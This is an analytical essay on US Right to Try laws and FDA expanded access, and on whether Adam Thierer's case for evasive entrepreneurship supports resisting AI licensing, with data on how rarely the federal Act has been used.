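# Right to Try laws and evasive entrepreneurship as a precedent for resisting AI licensing

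## What do expanded access and the Right to Try laws allow?

Right to Try laws are American statutes that let seriously ill patients receive some unapproved drugs without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines. They come up in arguments about AI licensing because it would require developers to get government approval before developing or releasing an AI model, much as new drugs need FDA approval. The policy analyst Adam Thierer counts Right to Try among the ways citizens get around regulators, and he expects people to evade precautionary rules in other fields too.

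### How the FDA controls access to a drug

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it. *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie, 2021), a report for members of Congress, describes the approval process. After laboratory and animal studies, the drug's sponsor (usually its manufacturer) files an investigational new drug application, which asks for permission to start testing in people. The application covers the study's design, the drug's chemistry and manufacture, and the investigators' qualifications. The sponsor must also promise that an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects research subjects, will review the trial before it starts and while it runs. The FDA then has 30 days to object by imposing a "clinical hold", which prevents the testing from going ahead.

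Trials normally run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a small number of volunteers to work out the dose, see how the body processes the drug and catch acute side effects. Phase 2 is the first test of whether the drug works. Phase 3 enrols enough patients to test statistically whether the drug makes a difference, and the sponsor then submits the results with its application for approval. The whole process takes ten years and costs roughly $1 billion on average, according to *Fighting for the "Right To Try" Unapproved Drugs* (Adriance 2014).

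Before an investigational drug is approved, patients usually get it by joining a trial. Many cannot join, because a trial may accept only people of a certain age or at a certain stage of the disease, or may already be full.

### How a patient gets expanded access

Expanded access, also called compassionate use, is the FDA's own route for these patients. According to FDA's *For Physicians*, a physician requesting access for a single patient first asks the manufacturer for a letter of authorization, which allows the FDA to consult the file that the manufacturer has already submitted. The physician sends this letter to the FDA with a short form, which the agency estimates takes about 45 minutes to complete. The physician also needs approval from an ethics board, though the board's chair or one designated member can give it without a meeting. Finally, the patient or a legal representative must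 consent in writing.

Treatment may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency gives notice. In an emergency, the physician can get authorization by telephone and start at once. The physician must then submit the written application within 15 working days and notify the ethics board of the treatment within five.

Both the physician and the FDA must weigh the risks. Under FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), the physician must conclude that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does. The FDA must separately find that the potential benefit justifies the risk, that the patient has a serious or life-threatening condition with no satisfactory alternative, that the patient cannot get the drug through a trial, and that supplying it will not interfere with the drug's development. The FDA's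 separate review matters because trial files are mostly confidential, so the agency may know of a danger that the physician cannot discover. It often cannot disclose the information behind a refusal, but it authorizes about 99% of requests.

### What the 2018 Act removes

Under the federal Right to Try Act, the physician certifies that the patient qualifies, obtains written consent and asks the company for the drug. If the company agrees, treatment can start. FDA's *Right to Try* describes the agency's role as receiving and posting certain information afterward.

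| Step | Expanded access for one patient | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | Judges that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease | Certifies that the patient has exhausted approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug |
| Company | Must agree to supply the drug | Must agree to supply the drug |
| FDA | Must authorize the treatment | Has no say in the request |
| Ethics board | Must approve, except in an emergency | Has no say in the request |
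| Patient's consent | Must meet federal rules for research subjects | Must be in writing; the Act does not define its content |
| Serious, unexpected reactions | The sponsor reports them within 7 or 15 days | The company reports serious adverse events once a year |

The *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018) limits the route to certain patients and drugs. Patients must have been diagnosed with a life-threatening disease or condition, have exhausted approved treatments, be unable to join a trial of the drug and have given written informed consent. The certifying physician must be in good standing and may not take direct payment from the manufacturer for the certification. "Life-threatening" covers more people than "terminally ill", the term the FDA had preferred. Scott Gottlieb, then head of the agency, pointed out that many chronic conditions are life-threatening but manageable; Bodie gives diabetes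 and heart disease as examples.

To be eligible under the Right to Try Act, a drug must have completed a phase 1 trial and have no FDA approval for any use. It must also either have an application for approval pending or be in an active trial meant to supply the main evidence that it works. The manufacturer must still be developing or producing it, and the FDA must not have placed it on clinical hold. The Act therefore removes the FDA from individual requests but still relies on its oversight of trials, and the FDA can block access to a particular drug under the Act by imposing a hold. Expanded access is available earlier, because a patient may get a drug through it while phase 1 is still under way.

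For eligible drugs and patients, the Act lifts the requirements for FDA approval and an investigational application, along with the federal rules on ethics boards and research consent. The company still may not promote the drug as safe or effective for the use under study, and it may charge only the direct costs of supplying it.

The Act also tries to reassure companies. A sponsor or manufacturer is not liable for harm from a drug it supplied in compliance with the Act. Physicians and others who prescribe or dispense the drug have the same protection unless they commit gross negligence, reckless or wilful misconduct, or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong). Companies may also fear that a very sick patient's death will count against a drug under review. The Act therefore bars the FDA from using the outcome of a Right to Try treatment to delay or harm the drug's application, unless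 the sponsor requests its use or the agency determines that the outcome is critical to judging safety. In the latter case, the agency must give the sponsor written notice with a public health justification. The fear may have been exaggerated, since the FDA knows of no case in which adverse events from expanded access prevented an approval.

The FDA cannot compel a company to supply a drug under expanded access, and the Right to Try Act creates no duty to supply one either. The Act even protects companies from liability for refusing. A company may refuse because it has made only a small quantity of the drug for early trials, or because handling individual requests would take staff away from the application for approval. In March 2014, the case of a seven-year-old boy with cancer drew national attention. No approved treatment had controlled his infection, and the FDA had the power to allow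 an experimental antiviral, but the manufacturer at first declined to provide it. In *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026), former FDA official Peter Lurie told FactCheck.org that companies are far more likely than the agency to refuse. In a statement attached to the Act, the Senate conceded that the law establishes no new entitlement and cannot create a cure where none exists.

### From the AIDS protests to the federal Act

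Pressure for earlier access to drugs goes back to the AIDS epidemic. In October 1988 activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental AIDS drugs. Adriance traces much of the expanded access programme to the agency's failings in that crisis.

The next campaign went through the courts. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001 without getting an unapproved drug that her doctors thought might save her. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the FDA, arguing that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to drugs that have passed limited safety trials. A district court rejected the claim in 2004. A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted it in 2006, but the full court reversed that decision 8 to 2 in August 2007, according to the FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit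 Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007). Judge Griffith (2007), writing for the majority, found no such right "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", the test that the Supreme Court uses for rights the Constitution does not list. He also rejected a self-defence argument because self-defence could not entitle people to take any level of risk regardless of the scientific evidence. The court suggested that patients take the matter to Congress, according to California Healthline's *Court Denies Terminally Ill Patients Access to Experimental Drugs*.

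Advocates went to the states first. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank in Arizona, wrote a model bill and promoted it to state legislatures. The bill went further than the lawsuit, which would have left the FDA some oversight. Colorado, Louisiana, Missouri, Michigan and Arizona adopted Right to Try laws in 2014. By the time of the federal Act, 41 states had such laws according to the Goldwater Institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026), or 40 according to Bodie.

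These laws had little direct legal force. A state could promise not to interfere with a patient's attempt to get a drug, and it could limit lawsuits under its own law, but it could not lift the federal ban on supplying unapproved drugs, because federal law prevails where the two conflict. Adriance conceded that the FDA might tolerate violations, as the federal government had done when Colorado and Washington legalized marijuana. But marijuana growers had a large market. A drug company would have made only a handful of sales and risked angering the agency that would later judge its product, so a careful lawyer would have told it to go through the FDA.

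According to Adriance, the reason to pass such laws anyway was persuasion, since each state debate drew attention to the cause and showed members of Congress, regulators and judges that respectable politicians supported it. The founder of the Abigail Alliance thought even a legal challenge to the state laws could be useful, because it would put more pressure on Congress and the FDA. Events fit this account fairly well. In January 2017, after 33 states had passed laws, members of Congress introduced the federal bill. The Senate passed it that August without a recorded vote, the House followed in May 2018 by 250 to 169, and President Trump signed it on May 30. It is harder to tell how much of this the state laws caused, because the campaign also relied heavily on the stories of individual patients, four of whom are named in the Act's full title.

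### Treatments made for a single patient

The Goldwater Institute has since begun a second state campaign, with a model law for treatments that doctors design around one patient's genes. Such treatments fit badly with a law that requires a completed phase 1 trial. In May 2026 the Goldwater Institute listed 18 states with laws of this kind: Arizona, Arkansas, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas and West Virginia. Deseret News (2026) also counts 18 but has Utah in place of Oklahoma. Utah's inclusion is doubtful, because the official summary of the Utah Legislature's *Right to Try Amendments* (2026) mentions additional circumstances in which a patient may obtain an investigational drug but does not mention individualized treatments.

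The new laws cover severely debilitating illnesses as well as life-threatening ones. They still require informed consent, and companies and hospitals can still decline to take part. They are stricter than the 2018 Act in requiring that treatment take place at an institution that has formally assured the federal government that it protects research subjects. Families can expect to pay, although a manufacturer may waive its charge.

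A state still cannot set aside the FDA's requirements. Supporters in Congress have therefore proposed amending the federal statute through the U.S. Senate's *Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026), a bill introduced on June 8.

### Exemption and evasion

The Goldwater Institute describes its general aim as a country where people are "free to act without first asking permission from the government". People can act without permission by persuading lawmakers to exempt certain cases, or by evasion, which means acting without a permission that the law still requires or when it is unclear whether the law requires one. A physician who treats a patient under the 2018 Act is using an exemption and breaks no rule. Someone who makes a drug at home and supplies it to patients without the FDA's permission is evading the law, even if the motive is good. Do-it-yourself projects such as Open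 Insulin raise that possibility.

A legislature's vote does not always settle whether a company is evading the law. Suppose that in 2015 a company had sent an investigational drug to a dying patient in Colorado, relying on the state's new law and without telling the FDA. State law would have allowed the delivery, but it would still have been evasion because the company lacked a permission that federal law required. From May 30, 2018, the company could lawfully make the same delivery if the patient and the drug met the conditions of the federal Right to Try Act.

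## How does Adam Thierer argue from medicine to AI licensing?

Thierer has worked at free-market think tanks since the early 1990s and is now at the R Street Institute in Washington. He is mainly interested in people who do not wait for a legislature to exempt them. In *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) defines an evasive entrepreneur as an innovator who does not always conform to social or legal norms. The book predicts that evasion will grow and defends some of it on moral grounds. These claims need separate support, because correctly predicting that people will evade taxes, for example, does not show that they are right to do so.

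### The prediction

Thierer's main target is the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a new product until its makers can prove that it will do no harm. He prefers permissionless innovation, which means allowing new technologies by default and dealing with harms as they appear. His prediction has five premises:

1. Technology changes faster than law. By the time regulators understand one product, others have appeared, and people do not want to give up the first. Thierer calls this the "pacing problem".
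2. Ordinary people acquire the means to get round rules. His examples include smartphones, 3D printers, private drones and cryptocurrencies.
3. Enforcement therefore costs more, both in money and in lost liberty.
4. Innovators can move to the jurisdiction whose rules suit them best, which he calls "innovation arbitrage".
5. If governments respond by tightening rules that people already think illogical, they may get more evasion instead of less. This is his "compliance paradox".

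He concludes that officials will have to reconsider many of the rules they now try to enforce.

Some technologies are easier to control than others. Thierer calls a technology "born free" if it appears outside any regulatory regime, and "born captive" if regulators already have rules that cover it. New drugs and most new medical devices are born captive, and his own evidence from medicine often shows people giving up instead of evading the rules. In *The Right to Try and the Future of the FDA*, Thierer (2016) quotes Tim Chang, a venture capitalist who had never backed a company that needed FDA review. Thierer also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who thought the regulatory burden would put off many entrepreneurs.

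Moving abroad does not always get a company around a regulator either. The FDA ordered 23andMe, which sells DNA tests by mail, to stop marketing its health analysis in the United States. British regulators allowed the test, and Thierer presents this as innovation arbitrage. But 23andMe could not market the analysis to Americans until the FDA relaxed its position, and then only for narrow purposes.

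### The defence

The moral argument has four premises:

1. People have a right to innovate and to earn a living, as part of a wider freedom to act as they wish without harming others.
2. The same freedom covers decisions about their own health.
3. Innovation is the main source of rising living standards, and many innovations began as essentially illegal acts.
4. Legislatures and courts no longer repair outdated rules reliably. Evasion pushes them to do so, because it shows the public what the rules have kept from them.

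From these Thierer concludes that society should tolerate, and often embrace, a certain amount of evasion.

Thierer made the medical part of this case in the 2016 paper, before the federal Right to Try Act existed. He begins with dying patients, writing that nobody owes them a particular drug, but that paternalistic ideas about their interests should not lead officials to stop them from seeking one. He then extends the principle to people who are not dying. He accepts that patients sometimes make rash decisions, often because they lack good information, so he would have the FDA mainly educate people about risk. The agency would keep its power to approve drugs for some time, though he expects that power to matter less. Doctors, hospitals and insurers would need clear proof of consent, or they would refuse to take part for fear of lawsuits.

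Thierer offers this as a moral claim and acknowledges that courts have generally found no such right, citing Abigail Alliance and other cases. His best practical evidence is off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA has not reviewed. He credits this practice with better care at lower cost.

An off-label drug, however, has already passed trials for another use. Most of what we know about an investigational drug comes from the trials that the approval system requires, and the files are mostly confidential. An agency limited to educating the public would need another way to get this information. Thierer mentions a proposed public database of how patients fare on drugs still awaiting approval, but it would collect data only after people had begun taking them.

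### Printed hands and home-made pancreases

The 2016 paper grew out of a 2015 essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *The Right to Try, 3D Printing, the Costs of Technological Control*. In it, Thierer discusses volunteers who design and 3D-print plastic artificial limbs, often giving them away. He classes the limbs as medical devices but observes that few of the makers ask the FDA for permission or for a "right to try". "They're just doing it", he writes. Right to Try campaigners, by contrast, were asking lawmakers for an exemption. Thierer later wrote that technology may in many cases give people a right to try before the law does.

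He then imagines a government determined to stop them and considers six things it could do.

| What government could try | Thierer's answer |
|---|---|
| Ban 3D printers | Too many people use them for too many uncontroversial purposes, and innovators would move abroad |
| Ban the inputs | These are mainly plastics and glue |
| Ban the blueprints | A ban would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech, and people would share copies online anyway |
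| Ban or fine particular companies | Much of the work takes place in private homes, often for no money |
| Ban sales | Sellers could take payment in Bitcoin, and many makers charge nothing |
| License the devices | Government could do this, but makers could evade the licence fairly easily, and it would deter useful inventions and encourage firms to court regulators |

The last row is the closest he comes in this essay to discussing AI licensing. His confidence that people could evade the licence depends on the facts in the other rows, which are cheap equipment with many uses, harmless materials, and makers who do not need to be paid. The example is also hypothetical. No government had a strong reason to stop volunteers from giving children plastic hands, so the example does not show how much a determined regulator could have prevented. Thierer also does not name a specific approval that the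 volunteers should have obtained, and it may have been unclear whether the law required one.

The example does link the prediction to the defence. He argues that at some point enforcement itself becomes an ethical matter, because regulators would have to spend huge sums and restrict everyone's liberty to make the rule work. A rule with a sensible purpose could then be wrong because of what it takes to enforce it. This argument is persuasive for artificial hands, but it becomes less so as the possible harm grows, because preventing a greater harm can justify more expensive and intrusive enforcement.

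Thierer discussed a riskier device in a 2016 post for the Technology Liberation Front. Dana Lewis, a Seattle resident with type 1 diabetes, had built a system that automatically adjusts her insulin in response to her blood sugar. She began using it in December 2014 and shared what she had learned. More than 50 people built such devices for themselves or their children, and a cardiologist was learning to program to make one for his one-year-old daughter. One father told the Wall Street Journal that diabetes and insulin were dangerous anyway, and he thought the home-made system lowered the risk.

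Thierer asks why these parents may lawfully do this when a company may not sell a similar product without approval. He suspects that regulators simply find companies easier to pursue. By his own account, the families were not breaking the law, but he predicts that more people will seek treatment outside the law unless the FDA changes. The children also complicate his moral case, since a parent who builds a device for a baby is making a decision about someone else's body. In a later Technology Liberation Front post on do-it-yourself biology, which also covers Open Insulin, Thierer grants that people's determination to improve their health does not make such technologies "safe or smart".

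### The step to AI

Thierer's argument about AI starts from the idea that digital technology was born free. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), given to a House subcommittee, he credits Congress's decisions in the 1990s with keeping the internet out of a "regulatory cage" and making the United States the leader in computing. Licensing would put AI models in much the same position as new drugs. He had already applied innovation arbitrage to AI in a 2021 article for The Hill, arguing that talent and money flow to whichever country gets its rules right.

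Thierer's most direct attack on licensing is *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an essay he wrote with Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission. They published it in June 2023 in response to a hearing the month before, where senators had discussed licences for powerful AI systems with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. They argue that a new agency makes sense only if it brings together special expertise. AI has a common technical core, but judging its use in policing takes different knowledge from judging its use in games, and existing agencies already have much of that knowledge. They also expect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates, because established AI companies would gain from rules that raised their rivals' costs.

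Their third concern is speed. Developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an official audit could be out of date before anyone finished it. Their one sentence here about developers leaving for other jurisdictions concerns burdensome audits and impact assessments, not licences. They do not mention Right to Try or predict that developers would disobey.

Thierer comes closer to his general prediction in a study from the same month, *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argues that code is much harder to control than uranium, and cites a claim that people can do AI research at home on ordinary computers. He calls proposals to pause AI development futile because many countries would refuse to stop while their adversaries carried on. But these countries differ from the volunteers with their printers, because a government that declines to join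 an international pause breaks no law, whereas evasion in Thierer's sense means private people getting round the rules of their own state.

The case against an "FDA for AI" returned in 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they had been "proven safe". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an Out of Control article that refers to the 2023 essay as its writers' own, responds by pointing to deaths caused by delayed drug approvals. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while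 many AI models last only 10 to 15 months. The article argues that holding back a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy.

This is a serious argument, though the writers do not weigh the estimates against the deaths that FDA review has prevented. They also mention the AIDS protest of 1988, but those activists were petitioning the FDA, so they were forerunners of the Right to Try campaign more than of the people who build their own devices.

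The arguments from delay and evasion are also hard to combine. A licensing requirement delays a model only if the developer obeys it, so a requirement that everyone could easily evade would cause few deaths through delay. Thierer could answer that large companies would obey while hobbyists and foreign developers would not. The requirement would then slow the firms that the government could most easily supervise anyway.

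Neither the essays nor the 2025 testimony connects Right to Try, evasion and AI licensing. In the testimony, Thierer asks Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models, whereas the Right to Try campaigners had used the states to pressure Congress. R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer on Evasive Entrepreneurship as Technology Liberation*, a summary of a podcast interview, comes closest to connecting them. It moves from 3D-printed prosthetics to AI regulation and ends with the hosts' advice to "criticize by creating" instead of lobbying Washington.

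Readers who treat Right to Try as a precedent for resisting AI licensing are therefore combining points from several of Thierer's works. The combined argument is roughly that patients and hobbyists got round a slow regulator in medicine, and software is easier to copy and move than a drug, so people would get round an AI licence too and would often be right to do so.

Other opponents of licensing do not use this argument. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objects that officials could use approvals to punish companies they dislike. He concedes, however, that the FDA's established procedure gives companies due process and some predictability, which he found lacking in the White House's informal handling of new models that summer.

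### How much evasion does he defend?

Thierer says he is not a crypto-anarchist, someone who hopes that encryption and similar tools will free people from the state altogether. He describes evasion as a way to get things done and gain a stronger position for when politicians eventually respond. For most new technologies he recommends "soft law", meaning guidance, industry standards and other arrangements that government does not enforce as strictly as statutes. Courts would deal with injuries through product liability and other ordinary lawsuits. In his 2025 testimony, he leaves room for new federal transparency requirements and liability rules for AI, and would have a federal standards centre oversee the safety of frontier models.

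Thierer also accepts precautionary rules for some dangers, but he has stated the test for them in two ways. In *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, a chapter of the 2020 book, he asks advocates of restriction to show that a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life and limb. In a later interview, R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he joins most of the same conditions with "and". The difference matters for AI because many people who favour licensing fear a catastrophe whose probability nobody can establish. Such a danger might pass the first version of the test but would fail the second.

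His view of particular dangers has also changed. In the 2020 chapter he dismissed scenarios of killer machines and AI "run amok" as far-fetched fantasies. By June 2023 he was writing that robotic weapons and pervasive facial recognition by the police might require some precautionary regulation. He still opposed a general system of prior approval for AI.

### Does he count only the successes?

Uber, Lyft and the volunteers who print prosthetic hands are attractive examples of evasion partly because they succeeded. Thierer acknowledges that disruptive acts are easy to defend afterwards, and writes that he wants to defend the process that leads to them. But anyone defending that process needs to know how often it goes wrong, and we can't work out from the many innovations that began illegally how many other illegal ventures injured people, cheated them or failed. The podcast hosts concede that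 people can use evasion for good or bad ends, and offer the counterexample of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange from the Bahamas and whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

Thierer's allies can reply that regulators benefit from a similar bias. The public sees the patients a bad drug has harmed but cannot identify the patients who would have lived if a good drug had arrived sooner. This is a fair objection to judging the FDA only by the disasters it has prevented, but it does not establish how often evasion turns out well.

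The prediction has the same weakness. 23andMe obeyed the FDA, and Thierer expects some crackdowns to work. To test the compliance paradox, a researcher would have to look at a range of rules that governments tightened, including those that people went on to obey.

### Who decides which laws to obey?

Thierer describes some evasion as "technological civil disobedience", the use of technology to refuse to obey rules that people find offensive, confusing, expensive or "perhaps just annoying and irrelevant". Civil disobedience usually means breaking a law openly, for reasons of conscience, and being prepared to accept the punishment. Thierer's definition has no such conditions, so it would cover a company that ignored a safety rule just to save money. He calls businesses that set out to change the law by challenging it "regulatory entrepreneurs". Such a company can win customers first, so that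 legislators then face voters who do not want to lose the service.

Part of his answer is that government still has the final say, since officials can prosecute the evader or change the rule. He adds that officials sometimes choose not to enforce the law, as when the FDA announced that it would use "enforcement discretion" for some smartphone apps that met its definition of a medical device. He also treats the public's embrace of a new service as a sign that the governed consent to it. This argument works fairly well for an adult who chooses a 3D-printed prosthetic hand and bears the risk that it breaks, but much less well where a rule protects other people, because a company's customers cannot consent on their behalf.

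He also relies on the claim that lawmakers rarely repair bad rules without being pushed in this way. Right to Try is an awkward case for him because its supporters shared his complaint about the FDA but got their exemption through public campaigning and votes. Thierer could reply that few causes have dying patients to speak for them, and that someone who wants to print a medical device or release an AI model could wait much longer for Congress to act.

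## Did Right to Try and Open Insulin get patients past the FDA?

Few drugs have reached patients through the federal Right to Try Act, although nobody outside the government can say how many patients received them. Open Insulin, a volunteer project to help communities make their own insulin, has produced small amounts in the laboratory but has not reported giving any to a patient.

### How many people have used the Act?

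Companies that supply a drug under the Act report to the FDA each year how many doses they supplied, how many patients they treated and for which conditions, and any serious adverse events they know of. FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) set March 31, 2023 as the deadline for the first reports, which had to cover the period since May 2018. The agency does not seem to have expected many reports, since it estimated their total cost to companies at about $5,300 a year.

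The FDA publishes much less than it collects. Its *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. In February 2026 it still had no figure for 2025. The summary counts drugs rather than patients, so one drug may have gone to a single person or to several hundred. The total of 21 may also count a drug twice if a company supplied it in two reporting periods.

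President Trump has repeatedly claimed that the Act "saved thousands of lives". *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* reports that the White House provided no evidence when FactCheck.org asked for it. The FDA did not respond to a request for the number of patients, and the Goldwater Institute replied that privacy laws prevent it from tracking them. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of "a handful of reported cases".

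The true number may be higher. *Expanded Access and Right To Try Requests* (2021) describes a survey of 238 cancer doctors in community practice between October 2019 and February 2020. About 14% had tried to get a drug through Right to Try, and 73% of those, or about 24 doctors, reported success. These doctors may have been using the same few drugs, relying on state laws, or confusing Right to Try with expanded access. Far more of the surveyed doctors (46%) had tried expanded access, and 89% of those got the drug.

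### How often does the FDA refuse?

The Act's main attraction was that it removed the FDA from the decision, so its value depended on how often the agency had been refusing. FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* gives figures for applications to treat a single patient:

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Requests not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,777 | 34 |
| 2020 | 9,242 | 41 |
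| 2021 | 2,261 | 13 |
| 2022 | 2,396 | 43 |
| 2023 | 2,288 | 27 |
| Total | 17,964 | 158 |

The FDA therefore allowed 17,806 requests and turned down about 32 a year. The 2020 figure includes 6,292 emergency requests for biological products, presumably because of COVID-19. Without those, the share allowed falls only from 99.1% to 98.7%.

The FDA more often refused non-emergency requests for biological products, which include vaccines and cell therapies. It turned down 46 of 736, or about 6%. Patients who wanted these treatments had more reason to look for a way around the agency, but they still usually got permission.

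Supporters of Right to Try reply that the approval rate is misleading because it leaves out patients whose doctors never apply. *The Track Record of Right to Try and Why It Matters*, a Cato Unbound essay by a lawyer for a Houston cancer doctor who used the Texas law, makes this case. It cites the FDA's own estimate, printed on the form, that the initial paperwork took 100 hours, though the agency disputed that figure. It also quotes the head of clinical trials at a California university, who said that doctors ask the FDA informally first and apply only if the answer is encouraging.

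This is a reasonable objection, though the FDA has since made the paperwork much lighter, introducing its 45-minute form in 2016. Doctors still have to deal with several organisations. Earlier studies found that doctors had a good impression of expanded access but struggled to coordinate its many steps, according to *Navigating the Expanded Access Pathway to Investigational Drugs as an Academic Oncologist* (Fernandez Lynch, Salam and colleagues, 2023).

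The Act is a rough test of whether the FDA's procedure was the main obstacle to access. If it was, many more drugs should have become available once companies could skip it, but the FDA has counted 21 in more than six years. More than a quarter of the surveyed doctors who made a Right to Try request failed to get the drug, although the FDA had no say in those requests.

### Why do companies decline?

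The FDA considers an expanded access request only after the company has agreed to supply the drug, so its approval rate excludes patients whom companies turn away. Companies often have little of the drug to spare and gain little by supplying it at cost. The Act protects them from lawsuits, but not from bad publicity if a patient dies.

Drug companies also need the FDA's approval later. Alison Bateman-House, a bioethicist at New York University who studies access to unapproved drugs, told FactCheck.org that a company trying to bring a drug to market has no real incentive to avoid the agency. In *Right to Try One Year Later* (Brennan 2019), she explains that if a patient dies, the company wants to be able to say that the FDA was on board and "it wasn't just us being cowboys". The agency can also use confidential data from other patients to require changes to a treatment plan, which protects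 the company as well as the patient. Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson have said they support FDA oversight when they supply drugs outside trials.

Companies have some reason to worry that a bad outcome could hurt a drug's chances of approval. The Cato Unbound essay cites the drug company CytRx, whose share price plunged in 2014 when the FDA partly halted its trials after a patient died following compassionate use. The FDA did not use patient outcomes from Right to Try in reviewing any of the 21 drugs in its annual summaries, but a company deciding whether to treat someone cannot be sure this will continue.

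Even under expanded access, companies tend to wait until a drug is close to approval before supplying it to patients. Puthumana, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Availability of Investigational Medicines*, looked at 92 drugs that had expanded access programmes and later won approval. The median programme opened 10 months before approval, while the median drug spent more than six years in development. About 70% of the programmes began within six months before or after the company applied for approval. A patient who asks earlier may find that the company is not yet ready to supply anyone.

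Montana is now testing whether the chance to make a profit will change companies' minds. Under rules described in Hamzelou's *Montana's plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* (2026), a company can pay $12,500 to have a state board review a drug that has passed early testing. If the board approves the drug, the company may set its own price and sell it through special clinics, including to patients who are not terminally ill. The board had approved its first drug by September, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana's new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). But companies that take part risk trouble with the FDA, because the federal ban still applies.

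### The first known patients

The first person publicly known to have been treated under Right to Try was a patient at the University of California, Irvine, who had glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The treatment was an experimental vaccine made by ERC, a Belgian company. ERC told RAPS (2019), a professional society for regulatory specialists, that time was short and that Right to Try involved less paperwork and would probably be faster.

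Bateman-House and a colleague examined the case in The Cancer Letter's *Glioblastoma patient is first to receive treatment under Right to Try*. The hospital had followed California's law, which has stricter rules on consent and reporting than the federal Act. ERC had also notified the FDA, although neither law required it to. The agency acknowledged the notice in July 2018, but the patient did not start treatment until late November. Skipping the FDA's permission did not lead to quick treatment here, but the delay does not show that Right to Try was slower than expanded access, because some of that time probably went into making the personalized vaccine.

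The second publicly known patient had ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Brainstorm, which supplied the drug, later said it would not offer it to anyone else under Right to Try or expanded access. In early 2019 other people with ALS were still waiting, including one of the four patients named in the Act's title.

Some people expected much wider use. In May 2019 Richard Garr, who ran a company that organized Right to Try treatment, told Brennan that he expected to treat 200 to 300 ALS patients over the next year. He would not name the drug's maker. The FDA's published figures cannot show whether he treated that many, because all those patients would count as one drug.

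### The Houston clinic

The largest group of patients that supporters cite received treatment before the federal Act existed. The Goldwater Institute's *Texas Right To Try Law Being Used to Successfully Treat Cancer Patients* (2016) reports that Ebrahim Delpassand, a Houston doctor, had treated 78 terminally ill patients with a radioactive drug, LU-177, under the Texas law. The patients had neuroendocrine cancer, which starts in hormone-producing cells.

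The FDA had already allowed Delpassand to give patients an experimental treatment before he used the Texas law. He told RAPS he had been working under an FDA-authorized investigational application since June 2010. According to his lawyer's essay, the FDA let him run a trial of LU-177 for five years but then would not let him add more patients, so he continued under the Texas law. The drug had completed all three phases of trials and had been available in Europe for years.

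This is the best example of Right to Try getting patients past an FDA refusal. Two of the patients said they would otherwise have travelled to Switzerland for treatment. But if the 78 treatments fell outside Delpassand's existing federal authorization, he was evading the FDA's rules rather than exempt from them. He was also unusual in already having experience with the drug and a supply of it. Rachel Sachs, a law professor, pointed out that 37 states had passed such laws, but a leading supporter could offer only the testimonies of six patients, all treated by one doctor in one state.

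### Did the drugs help?

Nobody has published figures that show whether patients lived longer under Right to Try or expanded access. Companies do not have to say in their annual Right to Try reports whether the drug worked. For single-patient expanded access, the FDA requires a written summary of the results when treatment ends, but its public table gives only the number of requests and permissions.

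Individual stories can't settle the matter either. The Goldwater Institute describes the 78 Houston patients as "successfully" treated, but without a comparison group we can't tell how they would have fared otherwise. Puthumana and colleagues studied only drugs that later won approval, and they note that fewer than half of drugs ever do. Of the 92 drugs in their study, 90 were approved for the same use that patients had received them for, but this doesn't show that expanded access is a reliable source of good drugs.

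### Why one supporter thinks the law failed

Critics had predicted the Act would change little, because the FDA was not the only obstacle. Patricia Zettler, a law professor at Ohio State University, told FactCheck.org that with approval rates around 99% there was "no logical reason" to expect a dramatic change.

Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the Cato Institute who supported the Act, now accepts much of this. *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (Singer, May 2026) calls the law "a permission slip that rarely translates into access". Singer accepts that companies have reasons to hold back and does not want to force them to supply patients.

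He and the critics draw different conclusions. He thinks the law failed because it left the FDA in control of final approval, which gives companies strong reasons to avoid anything that might displease the agency. He would let independent organisations assess drugs and publish their findings, and leave the decision to patients and doctors.

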